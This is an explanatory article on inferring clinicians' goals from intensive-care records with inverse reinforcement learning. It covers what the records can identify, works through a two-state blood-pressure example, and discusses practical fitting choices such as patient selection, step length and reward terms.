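# Inferring clinicians' goals from treatment records: what can be identified, what simulators add, and whether a learned reward transfers to patients

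## The task and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring goals from a record of decisions. It searches for the reward function, which scores each situation and choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with that function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In medicine, the data usually come from electronic health records, which track vital signs, laboratory results and doses hour by hour for thousands of patients. Researchers hope to use these records to express numerically what the clinicians were trying to achieve, including how they weighed one aim against another.

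### Why anyone infers a reward

A chart records what clinicians did but seldom why. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, note that prescribers do not routinely document even the indication (the condition a drug is for), although this is recommended. *Accuracy of prescribing documentation by UK junior doctors undertaking psychiatry placements* reports a written rationale for 462 of 780 drugs (59%), with the share falling from 69% in the first month of the placement to 47% in the fourth. Ordering software can make this worse. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* describes hospitals where staff could see what had changed in a patient's treatment but could not document the reason in the system and look it up later.

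Even a complete list of indications would leave out most of what we need to know about clinicians' goals. "Hypotension" explains why a clinician chose a drug that raises blood pressure, but not how much risk from the drug the clinician would accept for a given rise. Asking clinicians only partly helps, because they may leave out goals that seem too obvious to mention. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, imagine an intensivist who says that the goal is to raise the pressure but doesn't mention wanting to keep the dose low. Free text in the record provides some of the missing information. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model grade patients' courses from their discharge summaries and learned a reward from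 the grades. Those summaries contain clinicians' judgements, but each admission has only one summary, written at the end, and its judgements are about the whole course rather than individual treatment decisions.

The alternative is to write the reward by hand, but the results are in dispute. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) compares rewards that different groups wrote for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One group gave +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. Another gave +15 or −15 at the end, plus terms throughout treatment for blood lactate and an organ failure score. An algorithm trained with such intermediate terms recommended lower doses for the sickest patients. The reward was only partly responsible, because the records contained no severely ill patients whom clinicians had left untreated, so the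 algorithm could not learn what happens to them.

How a reward weights its components matters as much as which components it includes. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained algorithms to set ventilators for Covid-19 patients, varying the weight given to short-term gas exchange relative to final outcomes such as survival. Of 17,182 treatment policies that scored well at first, 44% did poorly when rescored under other weightings. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tried 14 reward designs on 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry. Under a reward based on disability at three months, with a penalty for early deterioration, the algorithm appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0101 on the reward's scale (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that each patient's condition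 at admission predicted, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), because much of the original reward had measured how ill patients were when they arrived.

IRL aims to learn the weights from practice instead, but people may still write much of the reward by hand. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) wrote the components of their reward with clinicians' guidance and left only seven weights for the method to fit. Unlike a hand-written reward, IRL also requires the assumption that the clinicians were acting at least roughly optimally for some reward. Tan and colleagues think that real practice often violates this assumption, because expertise, local protocols and patients all vary.

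### Three uses, three standards of proof

Researchers want inferred rewards for different purposes, and evidence that is ample for one can be nearly worthless for another.

The most modest purpose of inferring clinicians' goals is to describe practice. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, distinguish describing existing behaviour relative to an ideal from prescribing improvements, and point out that the second depends on the first. A descriptive claim might be that clinicians on a unit weigh low blood pressure three times as heavily as exposure to the drug. To support it, a researcher has to show that the factor of three comes from the records and not from a choice made for convenience in fitting the model, and that the assumed link between goals and actions is a fair account of how these clinicians decide. *Explaining by Imitating* (2023) argues that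 reward functions are too indirect for transparency, and that a description of practice should directly state which actions people take and at what thresholds. This objection is stronger when the question is when clinicians start the drug than when it is what would make them stop.

A second purpose is imitation, which means building a program that treats patients as these clinicians do. The reward is only a means to this end, so a wrong reward does no harm as long as the program's actions match the clinicians'. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some imitation methods skip the reward altogether. The natural test of imitation is action agreement, the share of recorded treatments that the fitted policy reproduces, measured on patients held out from the fitting.

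The most demanding purpose is to choose treatments for new patients. Clinicians' past decisions are not enough to guide this choice if the new patients respond differently or the hospital has a new drug. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this problem to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a pattern fitted under the old circumstances may fail under the new ones. Choosing treatments therefore requires the reward that people actually face, not just one that reproduces their behavior. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat Stuart Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, since a small change in the environment can make a policy fail without changing the goals. That argument applies only if the learned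 reward is correct, and a good fit to the records does not establish that.

Choosing treatments also requires a reason to want the inferred goals pursued, which no fit to the records can supply. Riachi and colleagues observe that treating the records as demonstrations of optimal care undermines the hope of improving on that care. They still consider IRL useful as a starting point for design, because they think the reward behind better care is probably close to the reward behind current care.

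### The terms, on one small example

In this example, a patient in intensive care has either low or normal blood pressure. Each hour, the clinician either watches the patient or gives a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The numbers below are invented, and the problem is a much simplified version of the one Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez studied using real records.

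The **state**, s, is the description of the patient used to make the decision, which here is either low or normal. The **action**, a, is what the clinician does, which here is either watch or drug. Real studies use much more detailed states and actions. Tan and colleagues describe each patient with 48 variables in four-hour steps and allow 25 actions, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressor.

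The **transition model**, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s and the clinician takes action a. It assumes that earlier states and actions can be ignored, which is called the Markov assumption. This is harmless only if the state includes everything in the patient's history that is relevant to the future. The **policy**, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. With so few states, a researcher can estimate both by counting. For example, the estimate of π(drug | low) is the number of low-pressure hours with the drug divided by the total number of low-pressure hours.

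| Pressure now | Action | Chance of normal pressure next hour | How often clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Watch | 0.3 | 20% |
| Low | Drug | 0.7 | 80% |
| Normal | Watch | 0.9 | 90% |
| Normal | Drug | 0.9 | 10% |

The drug helps when a patient's pressure is low but doesn't affect the next hour's pressure when it is already normal. The policy and transition model together generate the record. A patient with low pressure has a 62% chance of normal pressure an hour later (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and over a long stay, pressure is low for about one hour in seven. We treat all these figures as exact, as if the records were endless.

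The **reward**, r(s, a), is the unknown. It is a number measuring how desirable the decision-maker finds it to be in state s and take action a for that hour. The example has four rewards, one for each row of the table.

Clinicians also consider future rewards. The **discount factor**, γ, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. In the example γ is 0.9, so a reward ten hours away counts about 35% as much as one now, and one unit of reward every hour for ever has a total discounted value of 10 units. The choice of γ affects how much the timing of an outcome matters. The sepsis study with the ±100 reward used 0.99, and Riachi and colleagues note that this penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones.

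The **value function**, V(s), is the total discounted future reward to expect from state s. Its companion, the action value Q(s, a), is the same total for someone who takes action a now and then carries on as usual. The first of the two Bellman equations links them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words: the long-run worth of an action is what it brings this hour, plus the discounted worth of wherever the patient may be next hour, each possibility weighted by its probability. For the drug at low pressure this gives

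Q(low, drug) = r(low, drug) + 0.9 · [0.7 · V(normal) + 0.3 · V(low)]

and for watching, the 0.7 and the 0.3 change places.

To say anything about rewards from actions, one needs a **behavioural model**, an assumed link from the worth of actions to the choice among them. If clinicians always took the best action, the drug would appear in all low-pressure hours or in none, barring exact ties, and 80% would be inexplicable. The usual remedy is the softmax model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

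π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / λ)

Here the sum runs over all available actions b, and λ is the temperature, which sets how strongly the clinician favours higher-value actions. If one of two actions is better by 1 unit, the clinician takes it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, almost always at 0.1, and about 52% of the time at 10. The worse an action is, the less often the clinician takes it, but its probability never reaches zero. The example sets λ to 1, which also fixes the unit of reward, because doubling both the temperature and every reward would leave the behaviour unchanged.

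The second Bellman equation gives the value of a state to someone who chooses in this way:

V(s) = λ · log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

The sum now runs over the actions a, and the logarithm is natural. The right-hand side is a smoothed maximum. When one action is far better than the rest, V(s) is almost exactly the Q of that action. When two are equally good and λ is 1, V(s) exceeds their common value by log 2, about 0.69. The excess is a bonus for variety, which people are assumed to value along with reward. Cao and colleagues explain that the softmax policy is the best one for an agent who maximises reward plus λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. As λ goes to zero, the bonus disappears and the equation becomes the ordinary one, in which V is the largest Q.

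Papers differ on this point and don't always make the difference clear. Yu and colleagues use the same exponential formula but compute Q for someone who will act perfectly from the next step onward. Benac and colleagues use the smoothed version, with a temperature of 0.3. The same records can yield different reward values under the two conventions, so anyone comparing published rewards should check which one the researchers used.

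### Reproducing behaviour and stating an aim

Many rewards can fit one policy, as two candidates for the table above show. The first adds reward for giving the drug when pressure is low, subtracts reward for giving it when pressure is normal, and puts no value on the pressure itself. The second adds reward for every hour at normal pressure and subtracts a fixed amount for each dose. With suitable numbers, either one makes a softmax clinician give the drug in exactly 80% of low-pressure hours and 10% of normal ones. Only the second resembles a goal that a clinician would acknowledge. The first makes low pressure the better state, because giving the drug earns reward only there. The difference doesn't matter for imitating the clinician on the same kind of patient, but it would matter a great deal for a patient in whom the drug barely works. Someone following the first reward would keep giving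 it hour after hour, while someone following the second would mostly stop.

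## What a perfect record of actions leaves open

Suppose we had unlimited blood-pressure records, so that every frequency in the table was exact. Suppose also that the clinicians knew nothing that wasn't in the records, and that we knew exactly how patients respond and how far the clinicians discount the future. No real dataset comes close to this, so anything these records leave open will stay open in real ones, however many patients a hospital adds. A quantity is **identifiable** if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, whatever the fitting method, and **partially identifiable** if they only narrow it to a set of possibilities. Even under these conditions, the reward is only partially identifiable.

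*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, assuming that rewards depend only on the state and that the decision-maker never errs. A reward belongs to this set if, in every state, the recorded action leads to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would lead to. A constant reward always belongs to the set because it makes all states equally valuable, so every policy is optimal.

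Many rewards that aren't constant also fit a perfect record. If a clinician gives the drug in every hour of low pressure and never at normal pressure, any reward that makes normal pressure at least as good as low pressure fits, whether the difference is a thousand units, a thousandth of a unit or zero. Ng and Russell therefore needed an extra rule to choose among the candidates. Cao and colleagues describe this rule as picking the reward that most sharply separates the recorded policy from the alternatives. The rule is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the record supports it.

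Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking that rewards can never be identified. The example depends on a decision-maker who never errs. A softmax clinician with a constant reward would give the drug in half of all hours, whatever the pressure, so the recorded rates of 80% and 10% rule out a constant reward. Under the softmax model, how often a clinician takes the worse action shows how much worse the clinician thinks it is.

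This information comes from the behavioural model as much as from the data. Suppose instead that the clinician always intends the best action but slips and picks one at random in a fixed share of hours (an "epsilon-greedy" policy). Then the 80% shows which action the clinician thinks is better but not how much better, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

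### Every reward that fits

For the softmax model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe the complete set of rewards that fit a policy. The derivation is short and uses only the equations already introduced.

The denominator of the softmax formula is the same sum that appears inside the logarithm in the equation for V(s), so it equals exp(V(s) / λ). The policy is therefore exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), and taking logarithms gives

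λ · log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The left-hand side comes straight from the record. It measures how far the long-run worth of each action falls below the value of the state. Now replace Q with its definition, the reward this hour plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearrange:

r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

We know every term on the right except V. Any reward that produces the recorded policy must have this form, with its own value function in place of V.

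Cao and colleagues prove that the record places no restriction on V. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the formula gives a reward for which v is the value function and the recorded policy is what a softmax clinician would do.

To see why, suppose v is the value function. Then Q(s, a) is λ · log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for V gives λ · log[exp(v(s) / λ) · Σ π(a | s)], which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation. It is also the only solution. Suppose two functions satisfied the equation and their largest difference in any state was m. The equation multiplies future values by γ, so the two right-hand sides could differ by at most γm. But each right-hand side equals the function itself, so m can't exceed γm. Since γ is below 1, m must be zero.

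Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so n numbers remain free, one for each state. The sepsis study by Tan and colleagues has 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, so each patient state has 25 unknown rewards but only 24 independent frequencies. The number of free values depends only on the number of states, so it grows when patients are described in finer detail, and recording treatment in finer detail doesn't reduce it.

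One of the n free numbers is harmless, because adding the same constant to v in every state adds a constant to every reward, which changes no decision. The other n − 1 matter because they determine how the reward compares one patient state with another.

The theorem also requires every action to have some chance of happening in every state. The logarithm of an action's frequency falls without limit as the frequency approaches zero. If the clinicians gave the drug in 1% of normal-pressure hours, the formula would put the drug 4.6 units below watching in that state. At 0.1% the gap would be 6.9 units, and at zero it would have no finite value.

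Economists had encountered this problem earlier, in models of how people make a sequence of choices. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published a similar result in 2002, in *Identifying dynamic discrete decision processes*. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that result and say the difference is in how the two models make choices random.

### The same record under three rewards

In the example, v has two entries. Setting v(low) to 0 removes the harmless constant and leaves one free number, v(normal). We call it the value gap because it measures how much better normal pressure is for a patient in the long run than low pressure. The table applies the formula to three values of the gap.

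| | Gap −3.27 | Gap 0 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: low pressure, watch | −0.73 | −1.61 | −4.31 |
| Reward: low pressure, drug | 1.84 | −0.22 | −6.52 |
| Reward: normal pressure, watch | −0.73 | −0.11 | 1.79 |
| Reward: normal pressure, drug | −2.92 | −2.30 | −0.40 |
| Drug minus watch, at low pressure | 2.56 | 1.39 | −2.21 |
| Drug minus watch, at normal pressure | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
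| Normal minus low, when watching | 0 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Predicted drug use at low and normal pressure | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% |

When the gap is 0, low and normal pressure are equally good in the long run, so the clinician can't be giving the drug because of its effect on the patient's future pressure. When pressure is low, the clinician values giving the drug itself 1.39 units more than watching.

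At a gap of 10, the clinician dislikes the drug. Giving it lowers the current hour's reward by about 2.21 units at either pressure, while low pressure lowers it by about 6.1. The clinician gives the drug because it raises the chance of normal pressure in the next hour by 0.4, which is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 units. Subtracting the 2.21 leaves the same net advantage of 1.39. The record determines this total but not how much of it comes from the current hour and how much from the future.

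A gap of −3.27 gives the odd reward from the end of the previous section, under which only the chance to give the drug at low pressure has value. We reject it because of what we knew about clinicians before we opened the records.

A gap of 0 is also implausible, but researchers can assume it without noticing. Many IRL methods assume that the probability of a whole course of treatment rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this treats the value function as constant, which implies that the decision-maker considers only the present step.

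One comparison doesn't depend on the gap. At normal pressure, the drug is worth 2.20 less than watching in every column, because the drug doesn't affect the next hour's pressure there and future rewards cancel out. Whenever two treatments give the same probabilities for the next state, the record determines the difference between their immediate rewards. The hours when a treatment doesn't affect the next state are therefore the most informative about how much clinicians dislike the treatment itself. This works only if the recorded state captures everything the treatment does.

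The long-run comparison of actions is identifiable too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to remove the free part of a reward before comparing it with another. The method takes any reference policy, computes its value function under the reward, and replaces each reward with the long-run gain or loss from taking that action once and then returning to the reference policy. With "always watch" as the reference, one dose at low pressure gains 2.56 units and one dose at normal pressure loses 2.20, in all three columns. Anyone comparing rewards fitted at two hospitals should do something like this first, because the raw numbers can differ as much as those in the table even when the hospitals agree on what to do for these patients.

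### Moving reward between hours and between outcomes

Changing v moves reward from one hour to another. This is an instance of **potential shaping**, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 as a way to alter a reward without altering the best policy. It is easiest to see with rewards that may also depend on the next state, s′. Assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and add this to the reward for every step:

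γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole stay, these additions nearly all cancel. Each state's potential is added when the patient arrives there and subtracted when the next step begins, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only −Φ for the patient's starting state remains. Treatment decisions can't affect that term, so the additions don't change any decision.

Shaping with Φ(normal) = −10 and Φ(low) = 0 turns the gap-0 column of the table into the gap-10 column. It subtracts 9 from the reward for each recovery from low to normal pressure, adds 10 for each fall from normal to low, and adds 1 for each hour that begins and ends at normal pressure. At low pressure, these terms average −6.3 with the drug and −2.7 without it. At normal pressure, they average +1.9 either way. Although the terms reward relapses and penalize recoveries, adding their averages to the gap-0 rewards gives exactly the gap-10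 rewards, in which low pressure is the state to avoid.

The other way to change a reward without changing behaviour is to move it between the possible outcomes of a single action, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. A clinician who acts on expected reward responds only to the average over next states, so any change that preserves this average for each state and action has no effect on behaviour. The drug at low pressure works 70% of the time. A bonus of 3 when it works and a penalty of 7 when it fails average out to zero, so this clinician would behave like one who doesn't care whether it works. If an outcome has zero probability, its reward can be any number, so a complication that no treatment in the records could have caused might carry a penalty of a million or none.

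The rewards in the running example depend only on the present state and the action, so they can't be redistributed. This is one reason to prefer the simpler form, though it means the reward can't separate how a clinician feels about an outcome from how they feel about the treatment that led to it.

### How much the behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under three models of behaviour. The first is the softmax used here, with the smoothed value function, which they call maximal causal entropy. The second is the softmax that Yu and colleagues used, which assumes perfect action from the next step on. The third is perfectly optimal behaviour.

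For both softmax models, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that replacing the entropy bonus with another strongly convex penalty on the policy changes the recovered reward but not the condition for identifying it.

Shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking of all policies, including those that no clinician has followed, as long as patients respond as before and the discount factor stays the same. In the example, for a patient who starts at low pressure, treating every low-pressure hour and no normal one is better than never treating by 5.94 units in every column of the table. A researcher who only wants a better policy for the same kind of patient can therefore use any of the candidate rewards, but the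 ambiguity matters if someone reads the numbers as what clinicians value or applies them to patients who respond differently.

Optimal behaviour is consistent with many more reward functions. A researcher can choose any value function, set the reward of each best action to match it, and give every other action any reward that keeps it worse. In the example, a clinician who always treats low pressure would fit a reward in which watching is slightly worse than the drug and one in which it is catastrophic. Such rewards have the same best policy but can rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate show that this happens in every decision problem except those with one state and two actions. If several actions tie for best and the decision-maker uses only some of them, the record may not even determine the full set of best policies.

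That is a problem for evaluating care, because a hospital that can't adopt the best policy, perhaps for lack of staff, needs to know which feasible policy is best. A reward inferred by assuming perfect behaviour is generally not enough to determine this.

### What a restricted reward buys

Most researchers write the reward as a formula with a few weights, rather than letting it take any value in any state. This restriction can be enough to remove the ambiguity.

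Suppose the reward consists of a fixed penalty for each dose and a fixed penalty for each hour of low pressure. The penalty for a dose must then be the same at low pressure as at normal pressure, where the record fixes it at 2.20. For a gap g, the formula gives the drug a reward at low pressure of 1.39 − 0.36g relative to watching. Setting this equal to −2.20 gives g = 9.95. The penalty for an hour of low pressure is then 6.08, and only the harmless constant remains undetermined. We could now report that these clinicians weigh an hour of low pressure 2.8 times as heavily as a dose.

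But that figure assumes that the penalty for a dose is the same at either pressure. Perhaps clinicians mind a dose only half as much when the patient needs it. The same calculation then gives a gap of 6.90 and a penalty of 4.68 for an hour of low pressure without the drug, which is 2.1 times the penalty for a dose at normal pressure. Both versions reproduce the record perfectly. The simple two-penalty reward could fit any other pair of percentages strictly between 0 and 100 just as well, because it has two weights to match two numbers, so its perfect fit here is no evidence that its form is right.

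The discount factor is an assumption of the same kind. If we keep the dose penalties equal and change γ from 0.9 to 0.5, the penalty for a dose stays at 2.20 but the penalty for low pressure rises to about 14. A clinician who cares less about the future must dislike low pressure much more to treat it as often.

Setting the reward for watching to zero in both states makes watching the baseline from which to measure the drug, but it also assumes something about how good the states are. It forces the gap to −3.27 and produces the reward for a clinician who values only giving the drug at low pressure. The assumption arises because this restriction subtracts a different constant from the rewards in each state. Subtracting the same constant from all the rewards would be harmless.

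Some restrictions on the reward can be tested against the record. Suppose the clinicians cared only about pressure, so that the reward depended on the state and not on the action. At normal pressure the drug has no effect on the next hour, so a softmax clinician would give it half the time. The recorded clinicians gave it 10% of the time, so no reward of this kind fits. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for a state-only reward to exist. For that reward to be unique up to a constant, the available actions must also differ enough in their effects to reveal every difference in value between states. When no exact solution exists, they suggest choosing the value function that comes closest by least squares, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. In the example, this gives a gap of 3.85 and a penalty for giving the drug of zero at low pressure and 2.20 at normal pressure.

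Skalse and Abate confirm that restricting the set of candidate rewards never increases the ambiguity, but they add the condition that the true reward must belong to the restricted set. If clinicians also care about something that no reward in the set includes, the method will still return a single answer, but its uniqueness isn't evidence that it is right. The ventilator study by Yu and colleagues fits seven weights to hand-written components, so the case for reading the weights as goals depends largely on how well the choice of components can be justified. Because there are many more frequencies than weights, a poor fit could count against those components, but a good fit wouldn't rule out others.

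### What a deadline could reveal

Kim and colleagues ask which decision processes allow the reward to be identified. They call a process weakly identifiable if behaviour reveals the decision-maker's preferences among whole courses of events from the same starting point, and strongly identifiable if behaviour reveals the reward of each state and action, up to one overall constant.

Their main results concern deterministic processes, in which each action has one certain effect, with a fixed starting state and a fixed number of steps. A maximum-entropy decision-maker in such a process chooses each possible course with a probability that depends directly on its total reward, so the process is always weakly identifiable. Inferring individual rewards from these totals requires enough variety among the courses. For example, if assessments and treatments always alternate, all courses from the same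 start contain assessments at the same times. Raising the reward for every assessment then adds the same amount to every total and doesn't change the decision-maker's behavior. If the process can stay in even one of these states for a step, the courses no longer all have assessments at the same times.

Kim and colleagues prove that this is the general rule for processes in which any state-action pair can eventually lead to any other. Given enough steps, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the lengths of the possible cycles have no common factor greater than 1. They can test this in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. They suggest that a neuroscientist studying what mice want should design the maze so that a mouse can stay put.

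A patient's condition can stay the same from one hour to the next, but the response to treatment is not deterministic. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample for random processes, in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. A constant reward and one that adds 10 units in a single state then produce the same behaviour, because no action makes that state more likely. Similarly, if no treatment affected blood pressure, no record of treatment could show how much clinicians cared about it. Kim and colleagues left open which random processes are identifiable, but noted a negative result from econometrics that rewards are not strongly identifiable when the process has no end and any state can follow any other, as in the blood-pressure example.

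Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random processes with a deadline. They assume that the reward function is the same at every step, that we know what each final state is worth, and that different sequences of actions lead patients to spend sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. Having at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states is enough, along with conditions like those for deterministic processes. The 25 treatments in the sepsis study could not meet this condition if more than 25 next states were possible, but the condition is not necessary.

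In the running example, a deadline makes it possible to distinguish two rewards that would fit an endless record equally well. Suppose that care ends at a known hour and that nothing afterwards counts. In the final hour, the clinician acts on immediate reward alone. With the gap-0 reward, the clinician likes giving the drug at low pressure and still gives it 80% of the time. With the gap-10 reward, the clinician dislikes giving the drug and can expect no later benefit from it, so use at low pressure falls to about 10%. One hour earlier, when the drug can still bring one hour of normal pressure, use with the gap-10 reward is about 50%.

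Clinicians still care about a patient after an intensive care stay ends and the data stop. A researcher could therefore use the last hours of a stay to identify the reward in this way only by first assuming how much normal pressure at discharge is worth. If it is worth 10 units more than low pressure, the gap-10 reward predicts 80% use at low pressure right up to the final hour, as the gap-0 reward does when the final state is worth nothing.

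## Fitting a reward to intensive-care records

The blood-pressure example began with exact frequencies for two states and two actions. A hospital database instead contains irregular measurements, infusions that staff start and adjust at odd times, and stays that last from hours to weeks. Before fitting a reward, a researcher has to choose which patients to include, the length of a time step, the state variables, the treatment categories and the terms of the reward. Each choice can change the inferred goal.

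Most clinical rewards fitted this way come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Similar results from two such studies may therefore reflect the habits of that one hospital.

### Which patients to include

Yu and colleagues' ventilator study began with 8,860 admissions of adults on invasive ventilation, in which a machine pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. They removed patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator and those whom the hospital did not successfully discharge, then kept the 707 admissions in which the sedative was propofol. They excluded deaths because a patient may die of something unrelated to the ventilator or the sedation.

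That is a fair worry, but the clinicians didn't know who would survive when they chose the treatment. With no deaths in the records, no fit can show how much extra time on a ventilator these clinicians would have accepted to avoid a death. Removing deaths can also distort the apparent effects of treatment. In 100 hours of low pressure in the running example, the clinicians give the drug in 80 and watch in 20, and the pressure stays low after 14 of those 20. Suppose five of the 14 belong to patients who later died, and excluding these patients removes no other hours. Watching now appears to restore normal pressure 40% of the time instead of 30%, and drug use at low pressure rises from 80% to 84%.

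If we assume, as before, that a dose carries the same penalty at either pressure, the fitted penalty for an hour of low pressure is 2.8 times the penalty for a dose in the full records and 4.4 times in the trimmed records. The clinicians' goals are the same in both, but the drug seems less effective in the trimmed records, so a larger penalty for low pressure is needed to explain why clinicians give the drug so often.

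*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) studied low blood pressure in 9,404 stays and included only patients who received at least two treatments in their first 72 hours. This filter excludes patients whom clinicians decided not to treat, so the remaining records make clinicians look more inclined to treat than they were. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) kept deaths among its 17,898 sepsis patients and modelled each course as ending either in death in hospital or in leaving intensive care alive, so the fit can at least use what happened to patients who died.

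### How long a step should be

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays and found that step size changed the learned policies. Steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall with one of their two training methods, but there was no consistent pattern with the other. They had to drop every stay too short to fill one eight-hour step, so a coarse step also affects which patients remain in the data. They fixed the reward in advance at 100 points for survival, so the experiment can't show how step size affects an inferred goal.

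In the running example, suppose a researcher groups the hours into pairs, takes the pressure at the start of each pair as the state, and counts the pair as treated if the clinician gives the drug in either hour. Sun and Tang use the same rule with more dose levels, recording the highest vasopressor dose within each step. The researcher also squares the discount factor, because each step is now twice as long, and assumes the dose penalty is the same at both pressures.

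| | One-hour steps | Two-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use when pressure starts low | 80% | 92% |
| Drug use when pressure starts normal | 10% | 25% |
| Drug's apparent effect on the chance of normal pressure at the end, starting low | +40 points | +11 points |
| The same, starting normal | 0 | −5 points |
| Fitted reward for giving the drug | −2.20 | +0.08 |

With two-hour steps, clinicians who dislike giving the drug appear not to mind it at all. This happens because grouping the hours into pairs hides the order of events within each pair. If a patient's pressure is normal in the first hour and then falls, the clinician usually gives the drug in the second. The grouped record shows only that a patient who started with normal pressure received the drug and did worse than average. Similarly, a patient with low pressure who recovers in the first hour without the drug usually doesn't need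 it in the second, so the untreated pairs include a large share of spontaneous recoveries.

Short steps create a different problem because many contain no new laboratory measurements. Yu and colleagues used ten-minute steps, but laboratories measure values such as arterial pH (the acidity of the blood) only every few hours. They filled the gaps by fitting a smooth curve to each patient's measurements. A curve fitted to a whole stay uses later measurements to estimate earlier values, so the state can contain information that nobody had at the time. Chang and colleagues instead carried the last measurement forward, which is cruder but closer to what a clinician would have seen.

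A ten-minute step also creates 144 ventilator decisions a day. Clinicians don't reconsider a ventilator that often, but the behavioural model treats every step as a fresh choice, so the reward must account for repeated choices to leave the machine running. Chang and colleagues justify their two-hour step on the grounds that fluids and vasopressors should take effect within that time. They warn that slower treatments would need longer steps or a reward that covers several steps ahead.

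### What clinicians could see, do and want

Yu and colleagues describe the patient with 13 variables, including vital signs, ventilator settings, age, weight and whether the patient is on the ventilator. The variables do not include the current propofol dose or any measure of how conscious the patient is, though anyone adjusting a sedative would normally want to know both. In the fit, the influence of these missing facts on clinicians' decisions is therefore either treated as randomness or attributed to the included variables.

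*OMG-RL* (Lim and Lee, 2024) made a similar omission in studying heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Clinicians adjust heparin mainly by a clotting time called aPTT. Lim and Lee left aPTT out of the state and used it afterwards to check the result, so their fitted reward could reflect this main target of treatment only through other variables correlated with it.

The treatment categories limit which preferences the records can reveal. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* describes a deliberately simple scheme with four classes: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both.

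A reward fitted to that 2021 study's categories could not show that clinicians want to keep the dose low, because small and large doses count as the same action. Lee and colleagues distinguish five vasopressor levels, but they treat fluids and mechanical ventilation as part of the patient's state rather than as decisions, so their method can't infer how clinicians trade fluids off against vasopressors.

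The terms included in the reward most directly limit which goals can be inferred. In the simplest of their models, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez let the reward depend on blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate, but not on the treatment, so it has no term for keeping the vasopressor dose low, the aim that their imagined intensivist left unstated. The reward that Chang and colleagues fitted depends only on the patient's predicted next state, so it has no term for the dose either. The resulting policy gave fluids and vasopressors more often and in higher doses than the clinicians did. Chang and colleagues suggest that their patient model's predictions may change only when doses are large, but a reward with no penalty for the dose could have the same effect on the policy.

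### Comparing totals, and why it failed

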